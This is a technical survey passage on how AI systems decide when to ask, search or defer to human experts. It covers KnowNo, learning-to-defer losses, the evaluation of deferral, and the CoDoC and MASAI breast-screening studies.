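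When several agents share one manager, the order in which the manager answers them also matters. Suppose a search has a 75% chance of settling an urgent task and a 10% chance of settling a less urgent one. If these are the only two tasks, the manager should deal with the urgent one first. But if a third task arrives that only the manager can settle, the manager should start with the less urgent of the original two, because the urgent task's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the manager free for the third. Wang and colleagues designed a method that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its costs were 18% to 31% lower on average than those of three standard rules for when to ask. Their model assumes that agents know the chances of success and that every answer is correct, which real agents can't count on.

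### Active learning: choosing which examples to label

In active learning, a system helps to choose the examples from which it learns. A common version works like this:

1. Train a classifier on a small set of labelled examples.
2. Run it on a large unlabelled collection and find the examples on which it is least certain.
3. Ask a person to label those examples.
4. Retrain the classifier and repeat.

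A label can be worth buying even if the current case matters little, because the label also improves later answers. If one label raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points over the next 1,000 cases, it prevents one error on average. If each error costs 10, the label is worth buying at any price below 10.

A hierarchy can show what to ask about each example. In the earlier dog example, the classifier's probabilities for a photograph were 0.46 for Labrador, 0.38 for golden retriever, 0.08 for beagle and 0.08 for cat. The swapped version exchanged the probabilities for golden retriever and cat. Total entropy is 1.63 bits in both versions, but it comes from different levels of the tree. To find each level's share, we calculate the entropy of each choice and weight it by the probability of reaching that choice.

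| Choice | Share of uncertainty, original | Share of uncertainty, swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Dog or cat? | 25% | 59% |
| If a dog, retriever or beagle? | 24% | 21% |
| If a retriever, Labrador or golden? | 51% | 20% |

For the original photograph, the system should ask someone who knows breeds, "Labrador or golden retriever?" For the swapped one, it should ask "dog or cat?", which almost anyone can answer easily. Developers can also add up these shares over thousands of photographs to find the branch where the classifier is weakest, then collect more examples there.

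Broad labels are cheaper, but Valmadre's tests on photographs of species suggest that a classifier may learn less from them. A branch also needs more labels when its members are more varied.

Choosing examples by uncertainty has two weaknesses. The classifier may keep selecting photographs that are too blurry for anyone to label, and it will never select a beagle that it confidently classifies as a cat. Labelling some randomly chosen examples can catch these confident errors.

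### KnowNo: a robot that asks when several actions remain

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a system called KnowNo that uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask. Suppose a user tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. KnowNo proceeds as follows:

1. A language model reads the instruction and a text description of the scene, then writes four possible actions. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
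2. The language model gives each option a probability, such as 0.50 for the plastic bowl, 0.35 for the metal bowl and 0.05 for each of the others.
3. The system keeps every option that reaches a threshold, such as 0.20.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the user to choose. Here both bowls remain, so it asks.

The researchers set the threshold using a calibration set of 400 scenarios in which they had marked the correct action. For a target of 85%, the threshold is roughly the level at which the system keeps the correct action in 85% of those scenarios. They make it slightly stricter so that a threshold based on the 400 scenarios they drew has a 99% chance of meeting the target.

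This guarantees that, in at least 85% of new scenarios, the correct action is among the options kept. If it is the only option, the robot performs it; otherwise, the user picks it out. For a plan with several steps, the researchers score each calibration example by its least confident correct step, so that the 85% applies to the whole plan. If it applied to each step separately, a plan with three independent steps might succeed only 61% of the time.

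Unlike the cost rule, the guarantee does not require accurate probabilities. When the researchers replaced Google's PaLM 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the new model favoured options D and E regardless of what they contained. Calibration compensated by making the system ask for help more often, in 86% of cases instead of 67%, so it still met its target.

#### What the guarantee assumes

As with image classifiers, the new scenarios must come from the same source as the calibration set. The user must always answer correctly. The text description must include the relevant objects, and the robot must be able to carry out the action it chooses. The last of these assumptions failed noticeably in tests with real robots:

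| Task and method | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food, simpler rule | – | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food, no help | – | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen tasks, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen tasks, simpler rule | – | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen tasks, no help | – | 62% | 51% | Never |

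The simpler rule adds options in order of probability until their total reaches a set level, which the researchers adjusted to match KnowNo's planning success rate. KnowNo needed fewer questions to reach that rate, though it still asked at least once in 92% of the food-sorting trials. In the kitchen, it chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of tasks, because the robot can fail while carrying out a correct plan. The guarantee doesn't cover such failures, which include the gripper dropping the bowl.

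KnowNo's test for asking can also differ from Chow's rule. With a threshold of 0.15, a robot that gives two of its five options probabilities of 0.80 and 0.16 keeps both and asks for help. If it instead gives one option 0.50 and the other four 0.125 each, it keeps only the first and acts, despite an even chance of being wrong. KnowNo's guarantee allows this because it holds only on average, but Chow's rule would be safer for a single dangerous action.

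#### What later work changed

KnowNo counts all failures equally, so fetching the wrong soda counts as much as microwaving a metal bowl. Dong and colleagues criticise confidence-based methods, including KnowNo, for ignoring how much worse some failures are than others. In their method, a language model lists possible questions, estimates how the user might answer each one, and asks the question with the highest net value. If no question has a positive net value, the model acts without asking.

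They tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses, recommending flights and shopping online. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. The method matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, and it has no threshold to tune. But it lacks KnowNo's guarantee. It uses the probabilities the model states, so an overconfident model will still ask too few questions. It also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only with a follow-up.

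*CAPTURE*'s rule allows for a user who makes mistakes, and Wang and colleagues' agents can search while they wait, so they do not rely only on the user. None of these methods combines KnowNo's guarantee with a way to count some errors as worse than others.

### Do language models search or ask when they are uncertain?

A language model with a search tool should search for facts it lacks, answer directly when it knows, and ask when the question is unclear. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, with and without search. Half of the questions were answerable. The other half had no known answer, contained a false premise or lacked context. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" lacks context because Georgia could be the country or the US state. For the unanswerable half, a refusal, a caveat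 or a request for clarification counted as correct.

Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, a relative gain of 24%, but reduced correct abstention on the unanswerable ones by a relative 12.8%. Much of this fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight models fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%.

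The results for missing context are more worrying. The models abstained or asked on only 27.7% of these questions without search and 22.0% with it, and the rate fell for seven of the nine models. A search can't determine which Georgia the user means, but it will easily find the capital of one of them, and the model may then stop looking for the ambiguity.

More reasoning effort didn't help. Raising it from low to high in OpenAI's o4-mini increased accuracy on answerable questions by half a percentage point, lowered abstention by 1.2 points, and almost tripled the computation per correct response. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for newer ones.

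One explanation for unnecessary searching is how agents are trained. *SAAS* (2026) describes a search agent trained with rewards that depended only on its final answer. The agent came to search by default, even when it could have answered without searching. By the end of training, about 50% of its continued searching was unnecessary. The cost rule predicts this when searching carries no penalty, because any search that might help is then worth making.

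Later searches also tend to find less. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (2026) found that, for GPT-5 and two other agents, the number of new relevant facts per search dropped sharply over the first three searches. The agents did not write better queries as they went on, so they were not learning from what earlier searches had missed.

Yona and colleagues argue that standard tests hide these problems, because an agent that searches for everything can score well without recognising what it already knows. They recommend penalising an agent for looking up facts it already knows, or for trusting a source that contradicts something it knows, even if its final answer is right.

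Training can make an agent's searching depend more closely on its uncertainty. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) describes an agent that estimates how much a search would improve the reliability of its next conclusion. The agent searched more often as its uncertainty rose. Both it and an earlier method, HiPRAG, searched frequently when uncertainty was high, but the new agent searched less than HiPRAG when uncertainty was low.

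## How can a system learn which cases to hand to a human?

A confidence threshold is a good rule for deferral only if the person who takes over is about equally reliable on every case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a program that checks for melanoma and is often wrong about melanomas that lack pigment. A threshold would send these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the program's uncertain answer is better.

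Suppose a classifier is 70% confident about each of two moles, and its confidence is accurate:

| | Dark mole | Mole without pigment |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's chance of being right | 70% | 70% |
| Doctor's chance of being right | 90% | 60% |
| Better choice | Defer | Answer |

A threshold on the classifier's confidence has to treat the two moles the same way. Answering both gives an average accuracy of 70%, and deferring both gives 75%. Deferring only the dark mole gives 80%.

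### The best rule when deferral is free

Learning to defer means training a system to make this choice from records of an expert's past decisions. The system has a classifier, h, and a deferral rule, r, which equals 1 if the expert should decide and 0 if the classifier should. For an input x with true answer y and expert's answer m, Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, define the combined error as the average over all cases of

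(1 − r(x)) × [1 if h(x) is wrong] + r(x) × [1 if m is wrong]

Only one of the two terms counts in any case. If the classifier answers, its expected error is lowest when it gives the most probable class, and equals 1 minus that class's probability. If the expert answers, the expected error is 1 − P(m = y | x). The choice on one input doesn't affect any other, so the combined error is lowest when the rule picks the smaller of these two numbers every time:

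Defer if P(m = y | x) ≥ the highest class probability P(y | x)

If consulting the expert has a cost, the expert's advantage must also be large enough to cover it, as in the cost rule for asking.

The expert may know things that are not in the input x. For example, a doctor can run further tests, and so may be right more often than any classifier that uses only a photograph. The deferral rule also uses only the photograph, so it can only estimate the doctor's average accuracy across the possible test results.

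Chow's rule for rejecting inputs is a special case of learning to defer. Madras and colleagues proved that learning to defer reduces to learning with a fixed penalty for rejection when the expert's loss is the same on every case.

### Deferral as an extra class

Madras and colleagues trained a classifier and a deferral rule to minimise the loss of the whole system. They tested it on predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend and how severe patients' illnesses were. Real human decisions were hard to obtain, so they trained a second neural network to stand in for the human and gave it information the classifier lacked. In one test, they flipped 30% of the stand-in's decisions about younger defendants. This made it less accurate overall than the classifier, but the best deferring systems were more accurate than either alone. These systems deferred more often on older defendants and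 less often on younger ones than a system trained with a fixed penalty for each deferral.

Mozannar and Sontag extended this approach to tasks with many classes and found a flaw in it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the classifier's training loss fell towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, so the system learned never to defer.

Their own method treats deferral as one more class. The network produces a score for each ordinary class and one for "defer", and softmax converts the scores into outputs that add up to 1. The system takes whichever option has the highest output. If p(y) is the output for the correct class and p(defer) is the output for deferral, the training loss on each example is

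−log p(y) − [1 if the expert is right, otherwise 0] × log p(defer)

If the expert was wrong, only the first term remains, which is the usual loss for training a classifier. If the expert was right, training raises both outputs, but each limits how far the other can rise because the total is fixed.

To see where this competition ends, consider many examples that look the same to the network. Each class has a weight in the average loss equal to its probability, and deferral has a weight equal to the expert's chance of being right. The average loss is lowest when the outputs are proportional to these weights, which add up to 1 + P(m = y | x). For the two moles, if "benign" is the classifier's best answer, the ideal outputs are:

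| | Dark mole | Mole without pigment |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.70 ÷ 1.9 = 0.37 | 0.70 ÷ 1.6 = **0.44** |
| Melanoma | 0.30 ÷ 1.9 = 0.16 | 0.30 ÷ 1.6 = 0.19 |
| Defer | 0.90 ÷ 1.9 = **0.47** | 0.60 ÷ 1.6 = 0.38 |

The system correctly defers the dark mole and answers on the other. Dividing every weight by the same number never changes which is largest, so a network that reaches the lowest possible training loss also follows the best deferral rule. This property, called consistency, matters because researchers cannot easily train a network on the number of errors directly. Standard training works by small adjustments, and most of them leave that number unchanged, so researchers minimise a smoother substitute. Consistency does not guarantee that a network trained on limited data will learn the best deferral rule.

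### The calibration problem

The outputs in the table lead to the right decisions, but they are not confidence scores. For the dark mole, the output for "benign" is 0.37, but the true probability that the mole is benign is 70%. In principle, the correct probabilities can be recovered from the outputs. Dividing p(defer) by 1 − p(defer) gives the doctor's chance of being right, which for the dark mole is 0.47 ÷ 0.53, or about 90%.

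For a real network, this calculation can give impossible results. Nothing keeps p(defer) below 0.5, and at 0.6 the doctor's estimated chance of being right is 150%. The decision to defer may still be correct, but a designer can't compare such an estimate with a consultation fee or use it to choose between two doctors.

Verma and Nalisnick fixed this in 2022 with a loss that *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) identifies as one-versus-all. The network separately estimates the probability that each class is correct and the probability that the expert will be right, rather than dividing a fixed total among all the options, so each estimate lies between 0 and 1. Cao and colleagues showed in 2023 that a modified softmax can also give valid estimates. Neither method guarantees accurate estimates.

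### Training together or adding a rule later

A simpler method trains one model to classify and another to predict when the expert will be right. The system defers when the expert's predicted chance of being right is higher than the classifier's. If these probabilities are accurate, this also gives the best rule. But the classifier is trained without information about the expert, so its training may focus on cases that the expert will handle anyway.

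Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases and a classifier that can only separate classes with a straight line. No single line works for both groups, so a classifier trained on all the cases may fit neither. If the expert is perfect on one group, the system should send that group to the expert and fit the classifier only to the other.

They tested this on 200 simulated problems. Their method beat separate training by 6.4 percentage points on average when they removed the classifier's loss on cases the expert got right, but it had no advantage with the standard loss. Training with a consistent loss can therefore fail to find the best division of labour when the classifier is too simple. Researchers have since designed losses with stronger guarantees for restricted classifiers, though *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* notes that several extensions to multiple experts lack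 such guarantees.

Joint training also helped when data were scarce. With 2,000 training photographs and a simulated expert that recognised five of CIFAR-10's ten classes perfectly and guessed on the rest, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for separate training. With the full training set, the average gain across experts of different skill was only about 1 point. In the same tests, joint training beat a rule that deferred whenever the expert knew the class by 1.9 points. Unlike a confidence threshold, which ignores how reliable the expert is, that rule ignored how reliable the classifier was.

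Expert decisions are expensive to collect, so Mozannar and Sontag also ran a test with expert decisions for only 5,000 of 55,000 photographs. They trained a model to predict the expert's mistakes and used its predictions for the other 50,000. The expert was a simulated average human annotator, with answers drawn from real people's labels, and was right 95.2% of the time. The combined system was right 96.3% of the time and deferred about half of the photographs. Separate training deferred only a fifth of them but reached 95.1%, no better than asking the annotator about every photograph.

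On tweets that might contain hate speech, separate and joint training were about equally accurate. The classifier alone wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English 23 percentage points more often than other harmless tweets. For a simulated expert that was equally accurate on both groups, the gap was 3 points. With separate training, letting the classifier defer to this expert raised the gap to 45 points. Joint training did not reduce it significantly. Developers therefore have to check the combined system for bias, even if they have already checked both parts.

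Retraining the classifier is often impractical. In *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out that large language models are costly to retrain and that their training data may be private. In two-stage learning to defer, developers leave the models fixed and train only a router, which sends each input to a model or a person. The models can't specialise to suit the expert, but the same router design works with any model whose errors the developers can measure.

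### Experts whose reliability changes

Most of this work assumes that an expert is as reliable at the end of a shift as at the start. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning and 72% in the late morning.

If the expert's reliability changes over time, the best rule compares the classifier's confidence with the expert's current chance of being right. Mou and colleagues tried two ways to estimate that chance. One gives the network a separate "defer" output for each position in a sequence of cases. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information from case to case and receives as input whether the expert's last checked answer was correct.

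They tested both on sequences of 50 photographs, using simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell as that of three real annotators had. They also replayed the 200 answers each annotator had given. The table compares the recurrent version with a standard system that ignores time.

| Annotator | Accuracy, standard system | Accuracy, recurrent version | Gain with real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
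| 454 | 90.4% | 93.7% | 3.8 points |
| 1004 | 91.5% | 93.7% | 1.8 points |
| 54 | 93.9% | 94.8% | 0.8 points (within the margin of error) |

Annotator 454's accuracy dropped sharply after the thirtieth photograph, which left the most room for improvement. The separate outputs did about as well as the recurrent network. On chest X-rays, with a simulated radiologist who tired during each working day, both versions raised the average AUROC for detecting 14 findings from 0.79 to 0.84. The researchers exaggerated the radiologist's fatigue to make the methods easier to compare, so this gain is not an estimate of the improvement in a real hospital.

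Most of the benefit came from learning the expert's usual pattern over time. Withholding all feedback about the expert's answers lowered the score on the photographs by at most 0.4 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert had an unexpected lapse, because nothing else could reveal it. But the system gets an expert's results only on the cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired expert, it can't detect that the expert has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case just to check.

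### Experts with a queue

An expert can also be reliable but busy. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models a system in which a language model's uncertain answers join a queue for human review. Each deferral delays the questions behind it, so the system should defer only if the expected loss from the model's error exceeds the combined loss from the review and the extra waiting.

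In their main tests, an error costs 1, a review costs 0.25, and each waiting question costs 0.03 per round. The expert completes a review in 35% of rounds. If reviews were immediate, the system should defer whenever the model's chance of being right was below 75%. With the queue, their formulas give these thresholds for the last question of a session:

| Questions already waiting | Defer if the model's chance of being right is below |
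|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 7 | 9% |

The system also has to learn how reliable the model is. At first it has only a confidence signal, the agreement among 20 answers to the same question. It learns whether an answer was right only if it defers the question and the expert reaches it. A few lucky results can make the model look reliable at some level of agreement, and if the system then stops deferring at that level, it gets no more results to correct the estimate. To avoid this, Saketos and colleagues use the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the results so far. The system therefore defers more often at first and less as evidence builds up.

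The simulation used 100,000 questions for each combination of two small Qwen models and three question sets. On two sets of mathematics problems, agreement among a model's 20 answers was a reasonable guide to accuracy, and a system that took agreement at face value did about as well as the basic method. On medical exam questions, agreement was a poor guide. When all 20 answers matched, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. On these questions, taking agreement at face value produced 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of the method, measured against a policy that knew the true accuracies. The simulation assumed that the expert was always right.

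### One expert who is usually the best choice

A router can reach high accuracy by sending every case to the expert that is best on most of them. Training then does little to teach it when a specialist or a cheaper expert would be a better choice. Cortes and colleagues found this problem in an earlier two-stage method that chose among three Qwen 2.5 language models for mathematics and history questions.

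Their method, MILD, changes how training penalises a wrong choice. The router gives each expert a score, and the penalty depends on how far the right expert's score falls behind the others. MILD divides this difference by a number specific to the right expert. The number is smaller for experts who are rarely the best choice, so overlooking one of them is penalised more. In theory, the number should grow with the cube root of how often the expert is the best choice, other things being equal, so an expert who is best eight times as often as another would get a number twice as large.

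| | Largest model | Middle model | Smallest model | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Only errors count** | | | | |
| Best possible routing | 82.2% | 12.8% | 5.0% | – |
| Earlier method | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.438 |
| MILD | 83.3% | 10.4% | 6.2% | 0.425 |
| **Errors and running costs count** | | | | |
| Best possible routing | 31.2% | 12.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Earlier method | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.928 |
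| MILD | 17.9% | 8.3% | 73.8% | 0.813 |

When only errors counted, MILD's shares were close to the ideal, but its loss was barely lower than the earlier method's, and the difference was well within the variation between runs. A method can send each model the right number of questions and still choose the wrong questions for it. The improvement was clearer when running costs counted. There, giving all three models the same number produced a loss of 0.884, so the adjustment for rare experts accounted for much of MILD's gain.

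### Experts who need more information

Sometimes the best expert for a case is one who would be unreliable without extra information. A fraud investigator might do poorly with the basic record of a payment but very well with details of the device that made it. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a system to choose an expert and a source of information together, before it sees what the source contains. For each expert, the best source is the one with the lowest expected error plus fee, and "no source" is always an option. The system then compares the experts, each paired with their best option.

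Multiplying a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the expert's source of extra information is an obvious way to train such a system, but it can provably fail. Suppose one expert has an expected cost of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, while another has an expected cost of 0.20 either way. The system should choose the first expert without extra information. But one version of the multiplied loss scores each expert as twice the square root of the product of the two costs, which gives 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second. The system therefore picks the second expert, because the first expert's score includes the high cost of an option that nobody would use.

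Their alternative estimates the error of each combination directly, using one expert as a reference. If the reference is right 80% of the time, and another combination errs on 10% of the cases the reference gets right and 60% of the cases it gets wrong, that combination's overall error is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 20%. Every training record has the reference's results, so even records without any paid information improve the estimate.

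In tests on fact-checking and fraud detection, this method had the lowest average loss at every fee, though the differences were small. At one fee for fact-checking, for example, its loss was 0.576, compared with 0.584 for a method that treats each combination as a class. It usually did better with one source for each of many records than with all four sources for fewer records.

### Experts whose answers need correcting

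The method in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, by Montreuil and colleagues, for correcting predictable errors also deals with a problem that arises while the system is still learning the correction. The expert's early results look poor because the correction is unfinished. If the system stops asking the expert because of those results, it never gets the answers it needs to finish learning the correction.

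The method fits a curve that turns the gap between the expert's forecast and the system's own into a correction. When deciding whether to ask for another answer, it adds a bonus for experts whose corrected accuracy is still uncertain. It also gives less weight to results from cases on which it has little information, so that early errors have less effect.

Its total cost on the four test streams was 2% to 7% lower than that of the best alternative that used answers unchanged. On weather data from Jena, Germany, it requested an answer in 96% of cases at the lowest fee and 0.1% at a fee 50 times higher. Most of the improvement seems to come from the corrections, since a simpler rule for choosing experts did equally well on three of the four streams when given the same corrections.

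### Most of the experts are not people

None of these systems handed a live case to a person. The fact-checking, fraud detection and question-routing tests used other models as experts, and the weather tests used forecasting models and simulated sensors. The closest substitutes for human experts were the labels that Mozannar and Sontag sampled and the answers that Mou and colleagues replayed. Both came from people who had labelled photographs of everyday things, such as cats and lorries, without knowing that a system would later choose which of their answers to use.

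Simulated experts make experiments cheap and repeatable, and let researchers check whether a method finds a known pattern of strengths and weaknesses. But they have only the weaknesses their designers thought of. For instance, Mou and colleagues' simulated annotators became less accurate over time on all photographs equally, whereas fatigue may affect a real person's judgement mainly on difficult cases. Deferral also changes people's work, so someone who receives only the cases that are hard for a classifier may not perform as well as past records suggest.

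Errors in estimating a person's reliability can also weaken oversight. When a system calculates that its expert is tired, it hands over fewer cases, so fewer of its mistakes reach anyone who could catch them. Mou and colleagues recommend that experts always be able to override the system. They also warn that an employer could use the system's records of correct and incorrect answers to monitor individual workers, and argue that only the deferral rule should have access to those records.

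## How is deferral to humans evaluated?

When a system defers some cases to a person, the simplest measure of their combined performance is joint accuracy, the share of all final answers, from machine or person, that are right. Researchers plot joint accuracy against the share of cases deferred. The plot resembles a risk-coverage curve, except that a deferred case still gets an answer, which can be wrong.

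Suppose a machine would get 80 of 100 cases right on its own, and a human would get 85 right. The system keeps 70 cases and gets 66 of them right. It defers the other 30 to the human, who gets 24 right, so joint accuracy is 90%.

This result is better than the machine alone (80%) and the human alone (85%), which are the two ends of the curve. A third baseline is random deferral. If the system deferred 30 of the 100 cases at random, the machine would get 56 of the remaining 70 right (80%) and the human would get an average of 25.5 of the 30 right (85%), for a total of 81.5. Of the system's 10-point gain over the machine alone, 1.5 points therefore come from the human's higher accuracy and 8.5 from choosing the right cases to defer.

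The table extends the example to other shares of deferred cases.

| Share deferred | Machine right on kept cases | Human right on deferred cases | Joint accuracy | Random deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 of 100 | – | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 77 of 90 | 7 of 10 | 84% | 80.5% |
| 30% | 66 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 90% | 81.5% |
| 60% | 39 of 40 | 50 of 60 | 89% | 83% |
| 100% | – | 85 of 100 | 85% | 85% |

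Raising the deferral rate from 30% to 60% of 100 cases sends the human 30 more. The machine would have got 27 of these right and the human gets 26, so the human does more work and accuracy falls slightly. Even a perfect deferral rule can't fix the cases that both get wrong. If there are five of those, accuracy can't exceed 95%.

The human is right on 80% of the 30 deferred cases, below their overall average of 85%, and would have been right on 61 (87%) of the 70 cases the machine kept. Cases that are hard for a machine are often hard for people too. A manager who assumed 85% accuracy on the deferred cases would overestimate joint accuracy at 91.5%. Deferring these cases still makes sense, because the machine would have got only 14 of the 30 right.

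### Only one decision per case

In a working system, that figure of 14 may be unknown, because the records usually hold only the human's decisions on the deferred cases and the machine's decisions on the others. Deferral added ten right answers here, but someone who compared the success rates, 80% for the human and 94% for the machine, might conclude that it does harm.

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) treats evaluating deferral as a causal inference problem, like estimating the effect of a drug when each patient either takes it or doesn't. The treatment is deferral, and its effect on a case is the difference between the human's result and the machine's result on that case.

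Sometimes developers can still run the machine on the deferred cases, as when a website checks its own system for moderating hate speech. They can then calculate the average effect by subtracting the machine's accuracy on those cases from the human's, which in the example gives 80% − 47%, or 33 percentage points. Palomba and colleagues prove that the usual comparison, the system's accuracy minus the machine's, equals this effect multiplied by the share of cases deferred, here 0.3 × 33, or about 10 points. A system that rarely defers can therefore seem to gain little from deferral even if humans are much more accurate than the machine on the cases it hands over.

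In other settings, evaluators can't compare the machine's answer with the human's on the same case. A company may refuse to show an outside auditor the answers its system didn't use, or a hospital may have given a machine work that doctors used to do, and so have no doctors' decisions on those cases. Palomba and colleagues use regression discontinuity in these settings. Most deferring systems give each case a score and hand every case above a threshold to a human. Cases just above and just below the threshold are almost alike, but a human decides those above it and the machine decides those below. A jump in accuracy at the threshold therefore estimates the effect of deferring cases like these. The system should defer more if the human does better there, and less if the machine does.

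The estimate is valid only if neither the human's nor the machine's expected accuracy would change abruptly at the threshold. Evidence can disprove this assumption but cannot confirm it. The estimate also doesn't cover cases far from the threshold, including those the system scored highest for deferral.

Both approaches assume that deferring one case does not affect the result of another. This is doubtful when the expert is a person with limited time, because each extra case can tire the expert, as in the work of Mou and colleagues, or lengthen the queue that Saketos and colleagues modelled.

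#### Results on five datasets

Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferring systems on one artificial dataset and four real ones, then examined the most accurate system for each dataset in detail. On photographs of everyday objects, the average effect of deferral was 1.9 points when the system deferred every case and 26.5 points when it deferred a tenth of them. On hate speech, the effect rose from 1.9 to 29.5 points. On chest X-rays, it peaked at 20.9 points when the system deferred a fifth of the cases.

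The exception was photographs of galaxies, where deferring more than about 30% of the images lowered accuracy on the deferred ones. At 20% and 10%, the estimated effects were positive (6.8 and 9.6 points), but neither was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Joint accuracy rose at these settings, so someone looking only at the joint accuracy curve might have judged deferral a success.

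The method can also show who benefits from deferral. On the chest X-rays, deferral raised accuracy for male patients by up to 26.2 points. The estimates for female patients were smaller and not significantly different from zero. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral helped men but not women. A more cautious reading is that deferral helped men and its effect on women is uncertain, since a real effect can miss significance when the sample is small.

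The threshold method worked well on the artificial data. Its estimates favoured the machine when the system deferred at least 70% of cases and the human when it deferred 40% or less. The difference was not significant at 50% to 60%, where joint accuracy peaked. On the real datasets, most of the estimates were too imprecise to be useful, partly because few cases lie close to any one threshold.

### CoDoC: replaying past decisions

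Researchers can avoid the missing-data problem if clinicians have already judged every case. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues used such records to test CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow) in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023). CoDoC uses past cases to learn which confidence scores from an existing diagnostic model indicate that clinicians are more likely to be right than the model.

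The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women who attended two English screening centres between 2012 and 2015. Biopsies confirmed breast cancer in 414 of them within 39 months. England uses double reading, in which two specialists examine each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. Because few women have cancer, overall accuracy would mostly reflect how well a method clears healthy women. The researchers instead reported sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, and specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared.

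| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human reads per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

When it deferred to double reading, CoDoC detected cancers as well as the ordinary process did, with fewer false alarms and a third of the reading. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives, though the rounded specificities in the table imply a reduction of about 20%. Setting CoDoC to favour sensitivity raised sensitivity to 71.0% and lowered specificity to 95.1%.

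Their claim for the last row of the table is weaker. They describe deferral to a single reader as more accurate than double reading, using only 15% of that reader's workload. Deferral had slightly higher specificity, but its sensitivity was 3.2 points lower, which means about 13 more missed cancers among the 414 women who had the disease.

The researchers also tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using records of 23,954 people in Bangladesh. It reduced false positives for only three of them. The researchers checked whether a better rule could have helped the other two by training CoDoC directly on the test cases and allowing it up to ten separate ranges of scores in which to defer. Even with this advantage, there was almost no improvement. Both systems were much better than the radiologists, and their confidence scores did not identify cases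 on which a radiologist would do better. Developers can run the same check on past records before paying anyone to review deferred cases.

Deferral is more promising where people and machines have different strengths. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applies a similar approach to liver scans. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, and the model was better at diagnosing early fibrosis. The combined system needed 74% to 92% fewer radiologist assessments.

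The CoDoC study was retrospective. The specialists had read the mammograms years earlier, as part of their normal work, so their records can't show how well they would do if they read only the hard cases. Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical settings as hypothetical, and Dvijotham and colleagues called for prospective studies, which follow patients from the time of screening.

### MASAI: a randomised trial

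A randomised trial doesn't need two decisions on the same case, because it compares two groups of similar patients. The largest completed trial of this kind in breast screening is Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

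In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are missed at screening and diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

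| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

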